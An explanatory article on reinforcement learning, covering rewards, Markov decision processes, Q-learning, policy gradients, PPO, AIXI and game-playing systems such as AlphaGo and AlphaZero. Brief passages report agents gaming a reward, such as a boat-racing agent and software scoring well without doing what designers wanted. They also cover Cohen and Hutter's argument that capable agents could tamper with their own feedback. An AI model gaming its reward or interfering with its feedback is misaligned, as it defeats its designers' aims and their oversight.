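# Reinforcement learning from a defined reward: how agents maximise it and when that becomes dangerous

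## What is reinforcement learning, and what is a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to act so as to maximise the total of a number, called the reward, over time. The software isn't shown the right action. It tries different actions, receives the rewards that follow, and shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward. Engineers have used the method to build programs that beat people at chess and Go, to control plasma in fusion experiments and, more recently, to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The method has also produced software that earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, and some researchers think that a capable enough version would be dangerous.

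### The loop of observation, action and reward

The agent is the software that learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the standard account, in which time is divided into steps. At step t the agent receives a description of its situation, the state Sₜ, and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. The reward is always a single number, however complex the states and actions are. For a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, the state might be a list of sensor readings, the action a target temperature and stirring rate, and the reward how fast the bacteria produce the chemical.

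The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of taking action a in state s. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the total reward from now on. For a game that ends, a plain sum will do. For a task that goes on indefinitely a plain sum can be infinite, so later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the next reward counts in full, and a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after it counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy.

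A Markov decision process combines these pieces in a mathematical model. It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

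Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, on a low battery, go and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running flat gives a reward of −3, because somebody has to rescue the robot and charge it. Suppose, for illustration, that a search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in 0.3. A search on a high battery drains it to low three times in ten, and a search on a low battery runs it flat three times in ten. A myopic robot, with the discount factor γ at 0, considers only the next reward. On a low battery, its expected reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 for searching, 0.3 for waiting and 0 for recharging, so it searches. With γ at 0.9, and assuming the robot acts as well as it can afterwards, recharging is worth about 14.2, searching 13.7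 and waiting 13.1. The robot now recharges, even though the rewards are the same, because it gives more weight to later rewards.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, as well as whatever computes the reward, even if that computation happens inside the robot's body. The reward has to be outside the agent because it defines the task. This separation is an assumption in the mathematics, but in a real machine the reward passes through some sensor or memory, and whether the agent can tamper with it depends on how well it is protected.

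### Labels, defined rewards and reward models

In supervised learning, the more common approach to machine learning, a person supplies examples with the correct answers, and the software learns to extend the pattern to new cases. A reinforcement learning agent gets only a score for what it did, so it can't tell from the score whether another action would have done better. It therefore has to explore, trying actions that look worse in case they aren't, and work out which of its earlier actions earned a reward that came late. Sutton noticed the gap as a student in the 1970s, when the research he could find was mostly about learning from examples. Animals "do things to get rewards," he told Communications of the ACM in *A Rewarding Line of Work*.

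An agent maximises whatever reward it receives, whether that reward is defined or learned. A defined reward comes from a stated rule or program, and might be a game's score, a sensor reading or the result of a test on a piece of code. This suits tasks where somebody can write down what success is, but for many tasks nobody can. For example, it is hard to say how many points an agent should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) takes this example from earlier work and mentions one response, which is to infer the reward from evidence such as people's behaviour or their comparisons between behaviours. A reward model is a network trained in this way to predict how a person would score an output. A defined reward can be wrong because its author left something out, and a reward model can also be wrong because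 it predicts people's scores badly.

### Origins

Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out how to judge between two treatments from small samples of patients, to help plan further research. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, writing in The Conversation in 2022, trace the reinforcement learning problem to his question of how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure the most people. Giving a patient the treatment that looks worse may reduce that patient's chance of a cure, but it provides information that may help the next one. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

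In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which computes the best policy in a Markov decision process by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. His method assumed that the whole process was known. Psychologists had already studied how animals learn without such knowledge. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that animals become more likely to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn in a similar way in 1948, and in the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, adding or removing coloured beads after each game depending on the result.

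The two lines of work came together in the 1980s. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins recalls imagining a small animal living inside a Markov decision process without knowing its structure, and asking whether it could learn the best policy one state at a time. Barto and Sutton had by then begun the series of papers that gave the field its main concepts and much of its mathematics. In March 2025 they received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work (University of Alberta, *Rich Sutton receives the 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, 2025).

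### Can a reward express any goal?

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If that is right, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

The hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is just for the agent to follow one particular policy, with a fixed action for each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that a designer can then give a reward of +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know what to do in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to discover. A more useful notion of a goal also ranks the behaviours that fall short of it,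 for example by placing standing still above walking into a fire.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what such a ranking must satisfy. They treat a goal as a preference over histories, meaning complete sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories, since actions have uncertain results. A reward that reproduces the preference exists if and only if the preference obeys five axioms. Four come from the classical theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

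- Completeness: the preference covers every pair of lotteries, though it may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: it contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two options in the same proportion with the same third option never changes which of them is better.
- Continuity: for any best, middling and worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.

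Those four already yield a reward of a kind. At every step, one pays the agent the change in how good its whole history has become. Computing that payment, however, can require a memory of everything that has ever happened. The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible, one that depends only on the latest step. It requires that placing the same step t in front of two histories multiply the gap in worth between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The gap may shrink or vanish, but it may not grow or reverse. The worth u of a history h then obeys

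u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history with step t placed in front. This is the discounted return again, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals break these rules. Consider a driverless taxi that should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety above a set level. A plan that falls below that level may meet it when averaged with a very safe plan. This can reverse the order of two plans, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such a constrained goal does not always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise a different objection, to completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure, but anyone who writes down a reward has to measure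 them on a single scale anyway. Abel and colleagues would keep the hypothesis but want researchers to know what they give up by using it.

Markov rewards also cannot express some kinds of risk aversion. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1, and the objective heavily penalises variation in the total. The agent should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. If the state doesn't record the first amount, no Markov reward can induce that choice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) examines such limits for whole classes of tasks.

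In a simple example from Abel and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid, its state is its position, and the designer wants it to keep moving in one direction, no matter which. No Markov reward makes the four one-direction policies better than all the rest. The reason is easier to see in a smaller case with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. If both policies earn the highest possible return, both actions must be optimal in each state. Every combination is then optimal, including the two policies that repeat an action, which the designer wanted to exclude.

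To estimate how often a task has no matching reward, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and returns a suitable reward, or reports that none exists.

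Much of this impossibility depends on how the designer describes the state. If the state also records the direction of the last move, the designer can easily reward "keep going the same way", and the cautious gambler's problem goes away once the state includes the first payment. Another limit shown in the same paper looks harder to escape in practice. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will end up in may therefore have no correct reward to write.

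### The designer's aim and the agent's reward

Even when a reward can express a goal, someone has to choose the reward's values, and simple choices can go wrong. One exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter describes a maze robot that receives +1 for getting out and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot never gets any faster, because a slow escape earns as much as a quick one. Adding a reward of −1 for every step spent inside would fix that. Sutton and Barto generally advise rewarding what one wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning, because one that was also rewarded for captures might take pieces and lose the game.

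The best reward for a limited agent can differ from the designer's own goal, although that advice seems to imply that the best reward is the goal itself, written down as faithfully as possible. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) scored a simulated bird by the worms it ate, which was the designer's goal, but allowed the reward that guided the bird's behaviour to be different. The bird lived on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, with one worm at a time at the end of a corridor. In one experiment, it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it kept no record of where it had already looked.

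With the designer's goal as its reward, this bird ate about 0.0000086 worms per step. A bird moving at random ate 0.0060, some 700 times as many. The researchers then searched for the reward that led to the most worms eaten. The best one put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. This reward made up for the bird's missing memory by keeping it moving. The bird then ate 0.0745 worms per step, about two-thirds of the 0.1153 eaten by an agent with a proper memory.

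Another experiment let the bird see everything but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The substitute reward helped most at intermediate depths. No worm could be more than eight steps away, and once the bird could plan that far ahead, the designer's own goal worked perfectly as the reward, so no substitute could do better. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a substitute reward disappears as agents become less limited. These are toy worlds, and the method tested each candidate reward against an exact count of what the designer wanted, which real designers often lack. Still, the experiments show that a good reward depends on the agent as well as the goal, and that a reward tuned to one agent's weaknesses may not suit a stronger one.

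Cohen and Hutter doubt that better agents make the designer's job easier, even though a strong planner can be given the true goal as its reward. Their argument concerns very capable agents that can interfere with their own feedback, and it does not depend on careless or malicious operators. They proposed that people might want to "hold off on making reinforcement learning agents too flexible and effective", which would mean deliberately limiting a method meant to make agents more effective.

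## How does an agent learn to maximise its reward?

An agent can learn from reward in two main ways. It can estimate how much reward each action leads to and pick the action with the highest estimate, or it can adjust its policy directly, so that actions that turned out well become more likely. Engineers can combine either approach with planning, in which the agent predicts the results of its actions before choosing one. These methods differ in whether the agent looks for high reward while it is acting or only repeats the kind of behaviour that earned reward in training.

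### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The value of a state s, its expected return under a policy π, is written vπ(s). Actions have values too: qπ(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows π. Both depend on the whole future, which makes them hard to measure directly. But the return always splits into the next reward and everything after it:

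Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

So the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. The Bellman equation writes this out in full, averaging over the actions the policy might choose and the results they might have:

vπ(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γvπ(s′)]

The first sum runs over the actions a, and the second over the possible next states s′ and rewards r. For the best possible policy, the agent takes the best next action instead of an average one, which gives an equation for the optimal action values, q∗:

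q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ max q∗(s′, a′)]

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a five-by-five grid. Any move from the best square, on the top edge, earns a reward of 10 and takes the agent to a square on the bottom edge. Walking into the edge of the grid gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. An agent that moves at random often hits the edge, so the bottom square is worth −1.3. The best square is then worth 10 − 0.9 × 1.3, or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward of 10. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight back up to collect another 10. This makes the bottom square worth 16.0 and the best square worth 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4. The rewards are the same under both policies, so the values differ only because the agent behaves differently.

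An agent that knows q∗ can pick the action with the highest number without looking ahead, because that number already includes the long-run consequences. But q∗ is hard to find. Solving the Bellman equation directly means solving one equation for every state and knowing all the probabilities p. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that a solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. So an agent usually has to use estimates, which it can learn from experience.

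### Q-learning in a corridor

Watkins's small animal, living in a Markov decision process that it did not understand, led him to a method for doing this. Q-learning, which he introduced in 1989, estimates q∗ without knowing the probabilities. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each step it changes one entry:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ max Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

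The brackets contain the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

A cleaning robot starts in square 1 of a four-square corridor and can move left or right. Stepping from square 3 onto the dirt in square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0. All entries start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the robot happens to move right every time for three episodes.

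In the first episode, the moves from squares 1 and 2 earn nothing and lead to squares whose entries are still 0, so their own entries stay at 0. The move from square 3 earns 1, and its entry goes halfway to that, to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from square 2 still earns nothing, but it leads to a square whose best action now has a value of 0.5. Its new estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its entry goes halfway, to 0.225. The entry for square 3 rises to 0.75. The entry for square 1 first changes in the third episode, to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

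| Moving right from | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Square 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Square 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.81 |

After more episodes, the entries approach 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which are the true discounted values of a reward one, two and three steps away. Moving left from square 2 is worth 0.729, because the robot then needs four steps instead of two to reach the dirt. Once the table is accurate, the robot in square 2 moves right because 0.9 is more than 0.729.

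In each episode, the reward affects entries only one square further back, so learning is slow in a long corridor. Sutton and Barto describe methods that add up several actual rewards and use an estimate for the rest. A three-step version would raise the entry for square 1 to 0.405 in the first episode.

### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose a crumb worth 0.2 lies just to the left of square 1, and picking it up also ends the episode. If the robot goes left first, the entry for that move rises to 0.1, while the entry for moving right is still 0. A robot that always takes the action with the highest entry will now go left in every episode and never find the dirt. Each action can either exploit what the robot already knows or explore, and this robot only exploits.

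A simple compromise is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions that gave noisy rewards. An agent that never explored earned about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems, because in the others its first tries of that action gave poor rewards and it never tried it again. With ε at 0.1, the agent usually found the best action early, but it could never choose that action more than 91% of the time because one step in ten was random. With ε at 0.01, it learned more slowly but would eventually have done better.

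Random actions can also be harmful. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With Q-learning, the agent learned the shortest path, along the edge, but kept falling off because one action in ten was random. Q-learning updates its values using the best next action, so they take no account of those random moves. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next. It learned a longer path away from the edge and earned more reward during training. If ε falls gradually to zero, both methods end up on the short path. A fall in a simulator only lowers the reward, but a real robot may break before it has learned to stay away from the edge.

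### When Q-learning is certain to work

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to q∗ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions.
- The rewards stay within fixed bounds, and later rewards count at a discount.
- The agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action.
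- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires the learning rate to shrink, but not too fast. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy it. Their sum is infinite, so the agent can correct any starting error, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise can average out. The corridor robot's constant rate of 0.5 breaks this condition, but its values converge anyway because nothing in the corridor is random.

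The proof uses an imaginary card game. Watkins and Dayan write each step of the agent's experience on a card and stack the cards in order, with the starting values on the bottom card. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action. With a probability equal to the learning rate, the player replays what happened on that card, and otherwise discards it and keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan show that the entries in the agent's table are exactly the optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real environment, so its optimal values approach the real ones.

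No real agent tries anything infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan note that this requirement is strong, but that no method could be certain of finding the best policy with a weaker one. The requirement for a table is a bigger obstacle in practice, because large problems have too many states. Engineers instead use a neural network to estimate the values, but changing the network to correct one value also changes others. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table. The theorem also takes the reward as given, so an agent that meets every condition will learn the best policy for a badly chosen reward just as reliably as for a good one.

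With limited experience, Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions. If several actions are equally good and the agent's estimates of them are noisy, the highest estimate will probably be too high. In an example from Sutton and Barto, moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while moving left leads to a choice of many actions that each give a very noisy reward averaging −0.1. Moving left is always a mistake, but Q-learning at first strongly prefers it, because at least one of those many actions usually has a positive estimate by luck. A variant called double Q-learning largely fixes this by keeping two tables of estimates, using one to choose the best action and the other to estimate its value.

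### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method changes the policy itself. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the method moves them in the direction that increases the expected return. The agent can't compute that direction exactly, because it doesn't know how the environment will respond to a different policy. It can estimate the direction from samples of its own behaviour, however. The classic version of the method, REINFORCE, makes this change for each action in an episode:

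θ ← θ + α (Gₜ − b(Sₜ)) ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

The last factor is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the action Aₜ more likely in that state. It is larger for unlikely actions, which compensates for the agent sampling them less often. The factor before it is the return that followed the action minus a baseline b, which is usually an estimate of the expected return from that state. The action becomes more likely if the return was higher than the baseline and less likely if it was lower.

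For example, suppose an agent at a junction goes left or right with equal probability, and its policy has one parameter for each direction. It goes right and gets a return of 5, compared with a baseline of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of going right rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. If the return had been 1, the probability would have fallen to about 0.45. Without a baseline, even a return of 1 would have raised it slightly, to about 0.52. The agent would still have learned on average, because better actions would have received bigger increases, but it would have needed many more samples. Sutton and Barto show that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided it does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out.

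One advantage of this approach is that the agent can learn to act at random in the right proportions. In another corridor from Sutton and Barto, each step gives a reward of −1 and the three squares before the goal look identical to the agent, but the controls are reversed in the middle square. An agent that always chooses left or always chooses right never reaches the goal. An ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 reaches it only because of its random moves, and has an expected return below −44 if it favours right and below −82 if it favours left. The best policy, which a policy gradient method can learn, chooses right with a probability of about 0.59 and has an expected return of about −11.6.

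With small enough steps, the policy improves on average until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters would help. A very different policy might still be better, and the method may never find it.

### Actor-critic methods and PPO

REINFORCE has to wait until the end of an episode to learn what the return was, and the return from a long episode depends on many actions and a good deal of luck. An actor-critic method trains a second network, or a second part of the same one, to estimate the values of states. The policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. After a single step, the agent can calculate

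δ = Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ)

where v is the critic's estimate. This is how much better or worse things look after the step than before it. Suppose the critic for the cleaning robot has learned that squares 1 and 2 are worth 0.81 and 0.9. If the robot moves left from square 2 to square 1, δ is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and that move becomes less likely straight away. The agent learns faster than with REINFORCE, but errors in the critic can now mislead the actor.

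Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used actor-critic method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to get more learning out of each batch of experience. An ordinary policy gradient method uses a batch for one update and then collects another. Repeating the update on the same batch often changes the policy far too much, because the batch describes how the old policy behaved and becomes less relevant as the policy changes. PPO discourages large changes. It works with the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and it maximises the average of

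min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This ε is unrelated to exploration, and Schulman and colleagues suggest setting it to 0.2. With that value, if an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out better than expected, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12, then stays flat. If the action turned out worse than expected, the objective rises until the probability falls to 0.08. Because the objective uses the smaller of the two terms, changes in the wrong direction still count in full, so later passes over the batch can correct them.

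In each round, several copies of the agent collect a batch of data by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and the critic helps estimate the advantages. The program then makes several passes over the batch to update the policy, and the updated policy collects the next batch.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping with ε at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. With no limit on changes to the policy, the score was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because one task went very badly. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old one's, scored 0.74 at best. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30, but ACER, a more complicated method, had the highest final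 score in 28, compared with 19 for PPO. PPO was attractive mainly because it learned quickly and was simple to program.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has become one of the most popular methods that learn from the current policy's behaviour, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes PPO as a starting point for training language models. Developers also train these models with GRPO, a relative of PPO.

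PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes in one round, but small changes can still add up to a large one over training. For example, an action whose probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20% each round passes 0.5 after 22 rounds. Keeping an agent close to a fixed base policy therefore requires another constraint, such as a KL penalty for diverging from it.

### Planning with a model

A model-based agent has a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for any action. The methods so far can all learn without one. The agent's designers may supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent may learn it from experience. A cleaning robot with an accurate map could work out in square 1 that three moves to the right are worth 0.81, without having reached the dirt before. The Q-learning robot needed three episodes before its entry for square 1 changed at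 all.

Sutton and Barto distinguish two ways to use a model. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve its table or policy before it meets the real situation. In decision-time planning, the agent waits until it reaches a state, then compares the predicted results of the actions available there. It can discard most of these calculations once it has acted. Decision-time planning suits tasks like chess, where a program may have minutes for a move, better than tasks that need an instant response.

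A planner can rarely follow every sequence of actions to its end, so it usually looks a limited number of steps ahead and uses estimated values for what comes after. Looking further ahead makes those estimates matter less. With γ at 0.9, discounting reduces the effect of an error in a value 44 steps away to less than a hundredth of its full size. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, chose better moves when it searched more deeply, but took longer over each one. Deeper search usually helps if the agent's model is perfect, but if the model is wrong, the agent may choose an action because it predicts a reward that doesn't exist.

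Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the most promising sequences of moves. The program starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well in earlier simulations, but also explores some others. When it reaches the edge of the tree of positions it has built so far, it may add a new position. It then plays out the rest of the game quickly with a simple policy and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. It repeats this until time runs out, then chooses a move, for example the one it has tried most often. AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, combines this kind of search with a neural network.

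### AIXI, the idealised limit

All these agents have limited experience and computing power. Marcus Hutter, who later wrote with Cohen about holding back such agents, asked in 2000 what an agent without those limits would do. His answer, AIXI, is a mathematical definition of an agent that plans over every environment a computer program could describe. At step t it chooses the action

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) w(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

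Each maximum is over the agent's next action, and each sum is over x, the observation and reward that might follow it, up to the agent's last step m. The formula therefore covers every possible future and assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action in each. The weight w sets how much each future counts. To calculate it, AIXI takes every program that would produce exactly the observations and rewards x₁…xₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ, and adds up 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. This excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. Among the rest, shorter programs count for more. A program of 100 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one of 110 bits. The agent thus prefers simple explanations of its experience but doesn't rule out complicated ones.

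No procedure can work out in general what every program will do, so AIXI's formula is uncomputable and nobody can build it. Researchers have built rough approximations that consider far fewer environments, and one of them learned to play a simple version of Pac-Man. Hutter also proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, but in 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that these results depend on the choice of programming language, and that with a suitable choice any policy counts as optimal in the same sense.

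AIXI is also modelled as separate from its environment. It receives observations and rewards and sends out actions. The environment can't damage or alter the agent in this model, whereas a real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. AIXI is still useful for reasoning about very capable agents because it defines exactly what it would mean to do nothing but maximise reward.

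### Which agents look for reward when they act?

AIXI and decision-time planners compare future rewards every time they choose an action, but a policy trained with PPO does not have to. Reward shaped its parameters during training, but afterwards it only takes in the state and produces probabilities for the actions. An engineer could then delete the critic and switch off the reward without changing the agent's behaviour. Q-learning is in between, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimated return but learned those estimates from past experience and does not look ahead.

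Suppose that training has ended, and someone moves the dirt from square 4 to a spot just left of square 1.

| Agent | What it does when it acts | What it does after the dirt has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-time planner | Predicts the rewards that would follow each action | Goes left, once its model includes the change |
| Q-learning agent | Compares stored estimates of the return | Keeps going right |
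| Policy trained with REINFORCE or PPO | Draws an action from its learned probabilities | Keeps going right |

If training continued, the agents in the last two rows could learn to go left too, but only after exploring and finding the dirt in its new place.

These categories describe the algorithms, but a large neural network may compute more than its algorithm requires. A policy gradient makes rewarded actions more likely, whatever calculation produced them. That calculation could be a fixed habit, a plan to reach some goal in the environment, or a prediction of what will earn reward. Knowing the training method is therefore not enough to tell whether a trained agent aims at reward.

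## What has reward maximisation achieved in games?

Many of reinforcement learning's best-known successes have come in games, which suit the method unusually well. Tesauro (1995) pointed out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a board game has a clear measure of performance, and that a computer can easily simulate the board and the rules. The reward can be exact because the rules determine who has won. A program can play millions of games against itself in a few days, and it can explore freely because a lost game harms nobody. Many video games also keep a running score that can serve as the reward, although the score doesn't always measure what the designers want, as an agent in a boat-racing game later showed.

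### From backgammon to Go

TD-Gammon, which Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, used a neural network to estimate who would win from a backgammon position. After each dice roll, it compared the positions it could reach and moved to the one with the best estimate. The only reward came at the end of the game. During play, the program adjusted its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one, much as in Q-learning. The dice also helped it learn, because they led it to positions it would not have chosen.

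Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the network reached a strong intermediate level when given only a plain description of the board. When he added hand-designed features, it came close to the best players in the world. The 1993 version trained on 1.5 million games, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*. In 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by only 8 points, and experts adopted some of its unusual opening moves.

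The company DeepMind built DQN, which applied Q-learning to Atari video games with a neural network instead of a table. The 2013 version played seven games, and the 2015 version played 49, using the same settings for every game. The network took the last four screen images as input and estimated the value of each joystick action. The reward was the change in the score, but DeepMind counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so small and large gains earned the same reward. To make learning more stable, the agent stored its experience and trained on random samples of it.

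After about 38 days' worth of play on each game, DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49. It scored almost nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points, and random exploration hardly ever gets that far.

Go was harder than backgammon because nobody had found a good way to evaluate its positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved program played 30 million more games, and a second network learned to predict the winner from one position in each. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a tree search.

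In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game went against centuries of Go theory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses examples like this to argue that reward-driven programs can discover new knowledge. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

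### AlphaZero in detail

AlphaZero extended this approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it came only at the end of the game. The program got nothing for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board.

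A single neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each legal move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. These guide a Monte Carlo tree search. In training, the program runs 800 simulations before each move. Every simulation follows moves through the tree, each time choosing the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

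Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s, a) is how many times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The number c equals 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653)/19,652), so it stays close to 1.25 in a search of this size. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full formula, and DeepMind's Matthew Lai posted the same constants for AlphaZero in a 2018 forum thread, *Alphazero news*.

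Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position, with results scored from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 79 visits and an average result of 0.60. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 9 visits and an average of 0.50. The formula gives A 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68 and B 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the search tries B next, although A has the higher average. If B's average stays at 0.50, its total drops below A's after five more visits, and the search goes back to A.

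When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network to get its two outputs and uses v as the result. Older versions of tree search played out the rest of the game instead. To vary the games in training, the program chooses each of the first 30 moves at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried that move. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search.

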